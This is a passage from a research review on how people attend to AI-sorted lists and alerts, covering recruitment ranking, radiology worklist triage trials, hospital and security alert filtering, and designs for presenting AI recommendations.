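*Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, late 2025) reported a larger experiment that did vary the order. For each of ten jobs, 142 online workers chose one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20. On average, 31% of choices came from the bottom half of the list when candidates were similarly qualified and 18% when their qualifications varied more. If neither rank nor merit mattered, the figure would be 50%. The gap between these results and 50% overstates position bias, because the order partly reflected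 how well candidates fitted the job, and people should choose better candidates more often.

A cleaner comparison showed the same candidates in two displays. Candidates in the bottom half received 27% of choices when full profiles were on the screen and 22% when participants had to click for details. Full profiles made the page longer, so the extra click seems to have deterred people more than the extra scrolling did. This supports the effort-based explanation.

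Half of the participants read that an AI had selected the candidates, but this made no significant difference to how often they chose from the bottom half. This is weak evidence against the account based on belief. The message said the AI had picked these candidates from 100 applicants, not that it had sorted them, and participants who did not see the message may have assumed the best candidates came first anyway.

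#### Equal exposure and unequal selection

Many fair-ranking methods aim to give each group equal exposure, an estimate of how much attention its members receive based on their positions in the list. Fabris and colleagues tested whether equal exposure leads to equal selection. They ranked candidates by fitness for the job, or in ways that favoured either European or non-European candidates, whom they distinguished by name.

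Ranking candidates by fitness gave both groups nearly equal exposure, but participants were still about 12% less likely to choose a non-European candidate. The gap widened to 22% when the order favoured Europeans and fell to 1% when it favoured non-Europeans. Ranking non-European candidates higher therefore offset their disadvantage without giving them an advantage. Under the order favouring Europeans, the gap was 41% where participants chose mostly from the top and 4% where they chose from further down.

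The disadvantage fell mainly on candidates whose profiles suggested recent migration, with employers and universities abroad and less common wording. Participants chose these candidates 12% of the time, compared with 18% for non-European candidates with European careers and 17% for Europeans. The researchers had designed the groups to be equally qualified, but some of the gap was due to wording, because people who rated the profiles with names and organisations hidden also gave recent migrants slightly lower marks.

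Equal exposure can give candidates an equal chance of being seen, but it does not correct how people judge the profiles they read. It is uncertain how far these results apply to professional recruiters, because Fabris and colleagues cite research showing that recruiters explore lists more deeply than ordinary searchers.

### Do AI agents favour the top too?

AI agents that shop for people also respond to rank. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 sessions by five language models with field data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more products than people did, and a low rank reduced their inspections less. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list, though this dip shrank when the models used more reasoning effort.

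*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found large position effects that differed between models. The two results can both be right, because an effect can be large and still be smaller than it is in people. An organisation that wants an agent to read the part of a queue that staff neglect would need to test the model it plans to use with the items in several orders.

### Why people miss rare targets

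Even people who examine every item tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported this low-prevalence effect in a laboratory study, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

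Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect among radiologists. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, where about 1% of cases then had cancer. Six of the hospital's 14 participating radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer.

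Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They wrongly reported 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible.

By the formulas given earlier, response bias (c) was about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so radiologists were more reluctant to report a problem when cancer was rare. Discrimination (d′) was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8. If radiologists had become more cautious but discriminated equally well, they would have missed about 17% of cancers when false positives fell from 27% to 20%. The misses beyond that could reflect poorer searching, but 50 healthy cases are too few to be confident of this.

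The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and may have had fewer interruptions. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, but a busy day can still impair a motivated reader's performance.

According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, one leading theory holds that when targets are rare, people can need more evidence before they report one, which makes them dismiss targets they have seen. They can also stop looking sooner, so they may not see a target at all. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, which would make the low-prevalence effect partly a matter of fading attention.

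The effect does not always occur. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes a fairly easy search of medical images in which people did not miss more of the rare targets. Caruso and colleagues review experiments in which the effect was stronger when people received feedback on their accuracy. Without feedback, it sometimes disappeared, and in some classification tasks people began to count milder cases as targets. Reviewers rarely get prompt feedback on low-ranked items, so the effect at the bottom of a queue could be weaker than in many experiments.

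A good ranking makes targets rare at the bottom of the list. Suppose 10 of 100 cases are real and an AI puts eight of them in the top 20. Prevalence is 40% in the top 20 but only 2.5% in the other 80, so readers may be most likely to miss the cases that the AI also got wrong. We found no test of this prediction in an AI-sorted queue, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from laboratory searches in which people see a cue indicating how likely a target is. These cues can produce a low-prevalence effect, and a low place in a ranked list might have a similar effect.

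### When does sorting help?

Sorting helps a reader find more real cases only if the gain at the top is greater than the loss at the bottom. Suppose a reader catches 80% of the real cases in an unsorted list, or eight of the ten in the example. When the list is sorted, she catches 95% of those in the top 20 and 40% of those below. These rates are assumptions, chosen to show how the balance works. If the AI places k of the ten real cases in the top 20, the number she catches is:

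0.95 × k + 0.40 × (10 − k) = 4 + 0.55 × k

This exceeds eight when k is more than about 7.3.

| Real cases in the top 20 | Caught in the top 20 | Caught below | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.1 |

An AI that places six of the ten real cases in the top fifth of the list puts three times as many there as chance would, but this reader still does worse with it than with no ranking. The last row shows the average result if she treated a random order as a good ranking.

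The break-even point depends heavily on how she reads the lower cases. In general, the share of real cases that the AI must place near the top is:

(unsorted catch rate − catch rate below) ÷ (catch rate at the top − catch rate below)

If she caught 70% of the lower cases, the rate Evans and colleagues found in the clinic, the AI would need to place only four of the ten in the top 20 to break even. If she never opened the lower cases, it would need to place about 8.4 there. The assumed 40% is close to the share of unmarked cancers that readers caught with AI in Taib and colleagues' study, but those readers also missed some of the same cancers without AI. Cases that an AI ranks low may be harder for people too, so reduced attention may not fully explain a low catch rate among them.

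The calculation also leaves out time. A patient with a brain bleed may benefit if a radiologist reads the scan an hour sooner, even if sorting does not change how many bleeds the radiologist finds that day.

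## Does filtering, tiering or reordering alerts help?

Filtering, tiering and reordering can reduce interruptions and bring urgent cases to someone's attention sooner. There is much less evidence that people then read the remaining alerts more carefully, or that these changes reduce harm to patients or organisations. A filter can also hide an important case, a low tier can make it look unimportant, and reordering can delay its review. Raising the alert threshold alone reduces false alarms but causes more misses, so the more promising designs use information that the original alert did not use.

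### Removing unpopular alerts

Removing an alert should help overloaded doctors by giving them less to read. If the alert was useless, the remaining alerts should also be more worth reading on average. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) studied one such removal at a Japanese university hospital. It surveyed the hospital's 615 doctors and dentists, of whom 154 replied. Among the 150 who prescribed drugs, 81% said there were too many alerts and 55% said they sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them.

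The hospital switched off two of the three alerts that doctors disliked most. One told doctors they were prescribing a "powerful drug" and required no action. The other appeared when a prescription contained seven or more drugs, and warned that the hospital would be paid less for it under a government policy to discourage overprescribing. Together they had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month.

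Takizawa and colleagues compared prescriptions in the 12 months before and after the removal. The share containing powerful drugs did not jump, but its trend turned slightly downward (p = 0.0109). The share containing seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point (p = 0.0096). Both changes were statistically significant, although the paper's abstract states that the removal did not significantly alter prescribing. The seven-drug alert seems to have influenced doctors, even though they had ranked it the second most bothersome of all. Similarly, the blood pressure alert in Samal and colleagues' trial appeared to work even though doctors mostly overrode it.

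The study had no comparison hospital, so something else may have caused the rise. The extra prescriptions may also have been good for patients, and Takizawa and colleagues observed no harm linked to the change. More importantly, they measured prescribing but not whether doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully, even though the other two were removed mainly for that purpose. A hospital could learn more by switching off an alert for a random half of its doctors and comparing how the two groups respond to the remaining alerts.

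### Repairing alerts that misfire

Some alerts have a good purpose but reach the wrong person or come at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for such alerts at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group with about 1,500 kinds of interrupting alert. The team ranked the alerts by how often staff overrode them in the first half of 2023, plotted the trends, and took the worst to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff. Eleven kinds of alert accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

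The most common alert asked staff to verify which drugs a patient had been taking before admission. Staff overrode 99% of its roughly 303,000 firings. Doctors and pharmacists share this task, and the alert interrupted doctors who started before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert, which prompted nurses to arrange an assessment for patients who might be suicidal, was overridden 98% of the time. The panel found that diagnoses such as depression on the patient's general problem list triggered it, whatever the reason for admission, and that nurses could not act from within the alert. A narrower trigger and a button for ordering the assessment would remove much of the annoyance without deleting a prompt about suicide risk.

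A third alert, which warned that an infected patient was not under the right isolation precautions, began firing far more often in April 2023. Technical staff found no errors in it or recent changes to it, but the clinic had ended universal masking at about that time, which changed the precautions that staff had to follow. An alert can therefore start to misfire when clinic policy changes, so alerts need to be reviewed more than once. Interviews also showed that the alert was originally meant for infection control administrators, and many of the bedside nurses who now received it thought the matter was outside their job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it silently to the administrators.

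Hospitals may not be free to fix every bad alert. About half of the interruptions at Mayo Clinic came from alerts connected with regulation or compliance. Ranking alerts by number of overrides favours the most frequent ones, so it can miss an alert that rarely fires but is usually wrong, or one that has stopped firing for patients who need it.

Al Wahsh and colleagues did not measure the long-term effect of repairs on fatigue or patients. A lower override rate after the repairs would not show that staff were paying more attention, because removing the worst alerts lowers the rate by itself, as with the children's hospital pharmacists described earlier. At Mayo Clinic, removing the 11 worst alerts would cut interruptions by about 44% and lower the override rate from roughly 84% to 75%.

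### Filtering allergy alerts

Masud and colleagues studied allergy alerts that compared a new prescription with the patient's allergy list but did not check whether the patient had already received the drug. They suggest that a filter using this information could suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts.

The lower figure is easier to defend because it counts only alerts for drugs that the patient received after staff recorded the allergy. The higher figure includes earlier doses, one of which may have caused the recorded reaction. Even a later dose is imperfect evidence of tolerance, because the study presumed that patients tolerated the drugs they were recorded as receiving. Patients can also become allergic to a drug they once tolerated, so the filter would have to stop suppressing alerts whenever staff recorded a new reaction.

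Masud and colleagues analysed past records and did not try the filter on working doctors. It might change doctors' behaviour less than a 52% reduction in alerts suggests. About 49,000 alerts a year would remain at this hospital. If none of the suppressed alerts mattered, the share of useful alerts would roughly double, for example from 5% to 10%. In that case, a doctor who had learned to ignore allergy alerts would still have little reason to read them, because nine out of ten would be useless.

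The hospital could also review the alerts for related drugs, which made up most of the total. Many of these involved pairs with a low risk of causing the same reaction, such as natural and synthetic opioids. But a rule that suppressed alerts for a whole class of drugs would also remove the warning for the occasional patient who reacts to both.

### Do severity tiers help?

Tiering keeps the alerts but presents them differently according to how serious they are. A hospital might block the most dangerous drug combinations, ask for a reason before allowing moderately risky ones, and show a line of text for the rest. The system would then interrupt doctors only when serious harm was possible.

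The best-known evidence is *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009). According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, it compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that tiered alerts by severity, compared with 34% at the hospital that didn't.

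Better attention alone could hardly produce a rate of exactly 100%. A hard stop, an alert that a doctor cannot clear without changing the order, would produce this result, but the figure would then show only that the software worked. The study was also a retrospective comparison of two hospitals, which may have differed in their staff, patients and other software. No later controlled trial appears to separate the effect of severity tiers from these differences.

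Labelling an alert "very severe" does not guarantee that doctors will heed it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 very severe interaction alerts at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021, and doctors overrode 88.2% of them. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused almost half of the alerts. The software checked for interactions over too long a period and did not use relevant patient details, such as heart rhythm measurements.

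Many of these overrides were probably reasonable. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. If that rate held for every override, hard stops would have blocked about 33,900 orders to catch roughly 1,100 that a pharmacist would have questioned. Some of the unnecessary blocks could have delayed treatment. The hospital would do better to correct the alert for the two blood thinners first, which could halve its top tier.

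Tiering also depends on agreement about what counts as severe. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that experts want severity to reflect the balance of risk and benefit from taking two drugs together. But the companies that supply the ratings know nothing about individual patients, and there is no consensus in the literature on the number or names of the levels. A rating based only on how bad the harm would be can also fill the top tier with harms that almost never happen, and doctors would soon learn to discount that tier.

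### How security software filters alerts

In security centres, suppression usually relies on a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort alerts. According to Ndichu and colleagues, developers typically train it on analysts' past decisions, along with each alert's type, source, destination, severity and frequency, and the importance of the computer involved. The developers then choose a threshold that hides as many alerts as possible while keeping the share of real attacks hidden below a limit, typically 2% in working systems. At the centre in the earlier example, which receives ten real alerts a day, a classifier at the 2% limit would hide about one real alert every five days.

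Training on past decisions can also preserve analysts' mistakes. If tired analysts habitually closed a certain kind of real attack as harmless, the classifier would learn to hide it, and nobody would see the examples that could correct the classifier. An attacker might exploit this by triggering the same harmless alert until analysts and software learn to ignore it.

Checking a random sample of suppressed alerts is a weak safeguard when attacks are rare. The filter in the earlier example held back about 99,000 alerts a day, one of them real. An analyst who checked 100 of these at random each day would find a real one about once every 2.7 years. She would find more by checking alerts that scored just below the threshold, since real attacks tend to score higher than harmless events.

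Risk scoring keeps more alerts available but changes which ones analysts see first. It combines an alert's severity with factors such as the importance of the computer, the user's normal behaviour and known attack methods. In a version called risk-based alerting, the software adds up the risk for each user or machine and alerts an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. Suppose a login from an unfamiliar country adds 20 points, a large file transfer adds 40 and the threshold is 50. The thief in the opening example would trigger an alert on the second event, although neither event alone would be enough.

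A careful thief could avoid this alert by spreading the theft over several accounts or waiting for the points to expire. The method also requires a good inventory of the organisation's computers and users, which some organisations lack. Ndichu and colleagues note that vendors report large reductions in alerts in their documentation, but that there is little peer-reviewed evaluation of commercial risk-based alerting.

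### Learning when to ask an analyst

Learning to defer means training a system to decide for itself which alerts it should handle and which it should pass to a person. A simple version of the rule compares the cost of closing an alert automatically with the cost of sending it to an analyst. The system should defer when:

p × M × (1 − m) > 1

Here p is the probability that the alert is real, M is the number of routine checks that would be as bad as missing one real attack, and m is the share of real alerts that the analyst misses. If M is 500 and m is 20%, the system should defer whenever p is above 0.25%.

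If the analyst is tired and misses 60%, the cut-off rises to 0.5%, because she is less likely to catch an attack and fewer alerts are worth her time. The system therefore needs an accurate estimate of how well she works, which may change once deferral begins, because she will see only the alerts that are difficult for the system to classify. The rule also assumes that the system's probabilities are correct. If the system wrongly gives a new kind of attack a very low probability, it will close the alert without showing it to anyone.

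Ndichu and colleagues describe a system by Jalalvand and colleagues (2025) that learns analysts' preferences, defers uncertain alerts to them and stores their answers for later training. Its reported accuracy on important alerts rose by 13% to 16% on one public dataset and by 60% to 67% on another, while deferrals fell by 37%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers used an unusual measure of accuracy and did not say what they compared the system with. They also simulated the analysts' feedback, so the experiment cannot show how real analysts would cope with a queue of uncertain alerts.

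### Few filters have been tried at work

Only 9 of the 87 core studies in Ndichu and colleagues' survey used real alerts from a security centre or took place in the field. Another 65 used public datasets or detailed simulations, and the other 13 had weaker evidence. Even studies that use real alerts may not involve working analysts, because researchers can test a classifier on a company's old records.

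Three of the nine studies did not test a filter or a ranking. Yang and colleagues measured how rare attacks are, and the other two studies looked at AI assistants. Microsoft tested its own product on 149 novices, who worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate with it, but the company knew who had the assistant and nobody has independently replicated the result. Singh and colleagues followed 45 working analysts who sent 3,090 queries to the language model GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts mostly used it to understand commands and write text, and the study did not measure whether their decisions improved.

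The remaining six were peer-reviewed tests of tools that filter or prioritise alerts, by Ban and colleagues (2021 and 2023), Aminanto and colleagues (2019 and 2020), van Ede and colleagues (2022) and Ghadermazi and colleagues (2024). The table gives the results as Ndichu and colleagues report them. AUC is the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen real alert higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

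| Study | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Aminanto and colleagues, 2019 | Flags unusual alerts as they arrive | AUC of 0.91 |
| Aminanto and colleagues, 2020 | Learns from earlier days and is tested on later ones | AUC of 0.93 and 31% lower false-positive rate |
| Ban and colleagues, 2021 | Classifier with a visual display | Caught 99.6% of highly critical alerts, with a 0.001% false-positive rate |
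| van Ede and colleagues, 2022 | Groups similar sequences of events so analysts can label a whole group | 91% less work for analysts |
| Ban and colleagues, 2023 | Classifier that treats misses as costlier than false alarms | 53% fewer false positives |
| Ghadermazi and colleagues, 2024 | Combines predictions with planning of analysts' work | More efficient queue |

The 2021 result is remarkable if it holds elsewhere. At a centre with 100,000 alerts a day, ten of them real, a filter this good would show the analyst about ten real alerts and one false one. Its false-positive rate is the 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson thought intrusion detectors would need. But the result applies to one class of alert at one organisation, and the information the classifier used is not public.

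Ndichu and colleagues classify all six papers as having involved analysts in the validation, but most of the results describe the software's accuracy or how much work it removed. None shows that analysts caught more attacks among the alerts they still saw. Ndichu and colleagues disclose that four of the six papers share authors with the survey, though other members of their team rated those four.

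A filter that works at one centre may fail at another, where normal activity looks different. Of the 87 studies, 79 tested their methods in only one environment. Performance can also decline as the organisation and its attackers change, and studies that mix old and new alerts when training a classifier tend to overestimate its future performance. Few studies have tested their filters against attackers who disguise their activity as harmless.

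### Moving urgent scans up the list

In radiology, AI can either notify the radiologist that a scan looks urgent or move the scan up the worklist. A notification works only if the radiologist notices it, interrupts her work and opens the scan. Reordering puts the urgent scan next on the worklist, so she opens it without departing from her usual routine.

*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Momin and colleagues of 38 studies of AI worklist triage. Active reordering cut the time to a finished report by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for notification alone. The difference was statistically significant, but because the comparison is between studies, it may partly reflect differences between hospitals, such as queue length.

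Health Imaging reports a similar result from one hospital, the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, where researchers used AI to find possible brain bleeds on head scans. Pop-up notifications had no effect on waiting times, while reordering the worklist cut the average wait by about 24%, from 15.75 minutes to 12.01.

Reordering helps most when routine cases would otherwise wait a long time. In *Advanced machine learning in action*, Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018) let an AI upgrade routine head scans to urgent for three months. *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU* reports that it upgraded 60 patients and that the median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes instead of 512, though the researchers did not record what happened to the patients. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, Ginat (2021) found no significant difference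 in how soon radiologists opened flagged and unflagged emergency scans, presumably because they already open emergency scans quickly without AI.

Reordering scans does not change the average wait if every scan takes equally long to read and the radiologist is never idle while scans are waiting. Moving one patient up makes others wait longer. This is worthwhile when a few patients need urgent treatment and the rest can safely wait, but only if the AI correctly identifies the urgent cases.

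### Why faster reports did not bring faster diagnoses

LungIMPACT, a randomised trial published in March 2026, tested whether reordering helps patients with lung cancer. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that general practices had requested at five English hospital trusts. The AI was available every day but prioritised X-rays only on randomly chosen days, so the trial separated the effect of reordering from any help the AI gave in reading the images.

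According to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, prioritisation reduced the median time to a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34. But among the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, not a significant difference (p = 0.84). The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. The stage of the cancers and the time to treatment did not differ significantly either.

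Woznitza explained that the delays came after the report, when patients had to wait for the result, a CT scan, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists. NHS guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 patients in the whole trial had one that soon. A report that arrives half a day earlier makes little difference if the patient then waits just as long for a scan.

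Even if every patient with cancer had been diagnosed 13 hours sooner, the trial could not have detected it. Thirteen hours is only about 1% of 46 days, and normal variation between patients left a confidence interval that ranged from 17% shorter to 16% longer diagnosis times with prioritisation. The trial does show that faster reports did not lead to the much larger time saving later on that the researchers had hoped for. Some of the 13 hours may also have been gained by delaying X-rays taken on days without prioritisation, because X-rays from different days can wait in the same queue.

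Reordering may help more where staff can act on the result immediately. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes a study of strokes caused by a blockage in a large artery. AI was associated with notifying the stroke team 22 minutes sooner after the scan and starting the procedure to clear the artery 23 minutes sooner after arrival. The two reductions were almost equal, as one would expect if the team was ready to act, but the paper does not describe the study as randomised.

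The AI is not always the cause of a large improvement later in the process. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* cites a study in which reports arrived eight minutes sooner and patients' stays were 46 minutes shorter. Getting a report eight minutes sooner would not normally shorten a stay by 46 minutes, so other changes at the hospital probably contributed.

Woznitza and colleagues advise against using AI to reorder worklists for this group of patients. They would rather have a suspicious result trigger a CT booking and a specialist referral before the patient leaves the department. That could save days, but a false alarm would then use up a CT scan and an appointment, whereas in a worklist it would only move other patients back a place in the queue.

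### What happens to cases moved down by mistake?

In LungIMPACT, the median time to diagnosis for patients with cancer was 38 days when both the AI and the radiologist found the X-ray abnormal, and 177 days when neither did. The patients in the second group waited mainly because nobody had a reason to investigate further, and they would probably have waited a long time in any order. These figures therefore do not measure the harm done by moving a case down the list.

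Another 53 patients had an X-ray that the AI flagged but the radiologist did not report as abnormal, and their median time to diagnosis was 106 days. Moving their X-rays up the list could not help if the radiologist dismissed the finding, so a second look at disagreements might be more useful than reordering the list. The AI and the radiologist disagreed on about 30% of all X-rays, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in nearly a quarter of those.

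A computer simulation gives a better idea of how long wrongly demoted cases wait. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) modelled about a million chest X-rays, using arrival and reporting times from a Hamburg hospital, and compared reading in order of arrival with several forms of AI prioritisation. The table shows the minutes until a finished report for patients with a pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) and for patients with normal X-rays.

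| Order | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal X-ray, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 80 | 890 | 80 |
| AI set for few false alarms | 36 | 1,178 | 114 |
| AI set for few misses | 37 | 1,293 | 102 |
| AI set for few false alarms, with a maximum wait | 39 | 979 | 114 |
| Perfect AI | 30 | 320 | 132 |

When set to give few false alarms, the AI missed 18% of pneumothoraxes. If it found nothing else wrong on one of these X-rays, it put the X-ray at the back of the list with the normal ones, where the average wait was nearly two hours. The average wait for all patients with a pneumothorax still fell by more than half, because the other 82% moved up the list. A hospital that tracked only this average would overlook the patients who waited longer than before.

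Reducing misses did not shorten the longest wait. To miss only 5% of each kind of finding, the AI had to raise many more false alarms, including for over 70% of the X-rays without a mass or a foreign object. It then flagged most X-rays as abnormal, so the few abnormal ones it still missed waited behind nearly all of the flagged ones. But the longest wait is a single extreme case, so small differences between the settings may not mean much.

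A maximum waiting time worked better. An X-ray that exceeds it moves to the front of the list, however the AI ranked it. This rule cut the longest wait for a pneumothorax from 1,178 minutes to 979 and barely changed the average. It does not solve the problem for some conditions, although Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that it does. The longest wait for congestion, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, was 1,357 minutes with the rule and 916 in order of arrival. A much shorter limit would not help, because nearly every X-ray would exceed it and the list would return to the order of arrival.

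Another option is to raise an X-ray's priority the longer it waits. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* describes a simulated system that considered both predicted urgency and waiting time. Waiting time matters because the AI can make mistakes. In one example from the article, it ranked an X-ray as normal although the image showed a shadow behind the heart. Suppose an urgent X-ray starts with ten points, a normal one starts with none, and each gains a point for every hour it waits. No X-ray can then be overtaken by one that arrived more than ten hours later, even if the AI wrongly ranked the earlier one as normal.

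In their simulation, Baltruschat and colleagues assume that the radiologist reads every X-ray equally well, wherever it falls in the list. In practice, she may be more likely to miss something at the bottom, where abnormal cases are rare. A patient whose X-ray is moved down the list could then face both a delay and a less careful reading.

Faster reporting can protect patients moved down the list from delay, but it may make careless readings more likely. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, then again at least four weeks later with an AI that reordered the list and drafted the reports. The average time from the start of a reporting session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82. Most of the gain must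 have come from faster reporting, because even normal X-rays, which reordering should have delayed, were reported much sooner. Reports on critical X-rays were ready after 42 minutes, compared with about 67 if they had sped up only as much as the average. Reordering may therefore have saved about 25 minutes, although only 28 X-rays were critical.

For X-rays that the AI rated normal, radiologists spent a median of two minutes on each without the AI and 12 seconds with it. Twelve seconds may be enough for a healthy patient, but an abnormal X-ray that the AI had rated normal would get the same quick look. The radiologists added findings that the AI had not flagged to 33 of the 1,054 reports. Sridharan and colleagues measured speed but not diagnostic accuracy, so we don't know how many other findings the radiologists missed.

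## Which ways of showing a recommendation help people judge it?

Changing how an AI's recommendations are displayed can easily make people follow them more or less often, but helping people tell the right recommendations from the wrong ones is much harder. Explanations of the AI's reasoning have done little to help so far. Pointing people to the relevant evidence without giving a verdict looks more promising, as does converting raw scores into figures they can act on, but the findings on both come from only a few settings.

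A display that only makes people more willing to follow the AI will improve their decisions if the AI is usually more accurate than they are, and worsen them if it is less accurate. So when a study reports higher accuracy, people may have deferred to a good AI without judging its advice any better.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the AI's cannot anchor on it and have to look at the evidence at least once. Other designs delay the recommendation to force a pause. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) note in *ContextBuddy* that such designs can reduce over-reliance but may also make people ignore good advice, particularly experienced security analysts who distrust AI.

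People sometimes give up right answers even when they answer before seeing an AI's recommendation. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, both before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one for about 1.0 of the 12 cars and from a wrong answer to a right one for 0.6, so the AI made them slightly less accurate. The researchers had made half of the recommendations wrong, and a better AI would probably have produced a net gain. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the students whose accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points when the AI was wrong had also answered first.

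Neither study had a group that saw the advice straight away, so they don't show whether answering first reduced the damage. Fogliato and colleagues made that comparison in their rearrest experiment and reported no clear difference in accuracy, though Guo and colleagues' reanalysis cast doubt on that result.

Pauses can also take a lot of time. If the analyst with 1,009 alerts a day had to wait 30 seconds for each recommendation, she would spend more than eight hours waiting. Recording her own answer first adds little work if she would have examined the alert anyway, but it removes the time she saves by accepting recommendations unread. That saving may be why her employer bought the system. A faster version would show her the AI's answer only when it differs from hers. If they agreed on 95% of alerts, she would need a second look at 5%. This would not catch alerts they both got wrong.

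Matschak and colleagues suggest another kind of pause, in which people who change their initial answer have to explain why. This adds work only when the AI has changed someone's mind, but it would discourage good changes as well as bad ones.

The order of a ranked worklist shows how urgent the AI rated each scan relative to the others. To hide some of this information, a hospital could show the 20 scans rated most urgent in random order, ahead of the rest, and reveal their scores only after the radiologist has read them. She would know that the AI rated all 20 as urgent, but not which ones it rated highest.

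### "Look here" or "do this"?

An attention signal marks something as important, while an action signal recommends what to do about it. *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared the two with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked such moments as critical. Players also played some games without help.

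Action signals and attention signals both led to better results than no help. Action signals improved the immediate move more, but on the following moves, without guidance, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Attention signals made players slow down and think, and their play also improved on later moves. For expert players, attention signals provided over 70% of the benefit of action signals. Less experienced players gained less from them, presumably because knowing that a moment is critical doesn't help much if you can't find a good move.

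Poulidis and colleagues believe that action signals reduced players' effort and interrupted their thinking. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues suggest another possibility in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026). Recommending the best move assumes that the player will go on to make the best follow-up moves, but she may not. A player who makes a sacrifice the AI recommends may end up in a position she doesn't understand, however hard she tries. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking other players, who hadn't seen any advice, to take over from the same positions. If they struggled as much, the positions would explain the difficulty.

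The difference matters because in most queues, unlike in chess, following the AI's advice on one item, such as locking an account, does not make the next item harder. A loss of effort could still carry over between items. The chess result may therefore be more relevant to long investigations, such as tracing a thief's route through a network, than to lists of separate items.

The chess AI was also highly accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to wrong signals. A false attention signal wastes time, whereas a false action signal can lead someone to do the wrong thing. But most ordinary alerts are attention signals, and people may start ignoring them when few are useful.

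#### Pointing to evidence without a verdict

An attention signal can also direct someone to particular evidence. Singh and colleagues built ContextBuddy, a tool that learns from past investigations which information helps with each kind of security alert. It might suggest that an analyst look at the number of data packets or their contents. It also shows evidence for and against each type of attack, but it doesn't recommend an answer.

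In a test with 13 people who were not security analysts, a version of ContextBuddy that made all its suggestions at once improved accuracy by 21.1% and reduced the time per alert by 24%. A version in which the user and the tool took turns choosing information had mixed results. The first version's shorter times suggest that people can think for themselves without working more slowly if the software helps them find the evidence.

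Thirteen novices are too few to show how much professionals would benefit, and experienced analysts may already know which information to check. The tool learned from simulated analysts because suitable records of real investigations are scarce. Even with good records, it could steer people away from the evidence of a new kind of attack, since analysts would not have needed that evidence in past investigations.

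### Do explanations help people spot wrong advice?

An explanation that conflicts with something the reviewer can see should expose the error. If an AI rejects a job applicant for lacking a degree that appears on the second page of her CV, a recruiter can catch the mistake by comparing the explanation with the CV. But the recruiter has to make that comparison, which takes effort that the recommendation was supposed to save.

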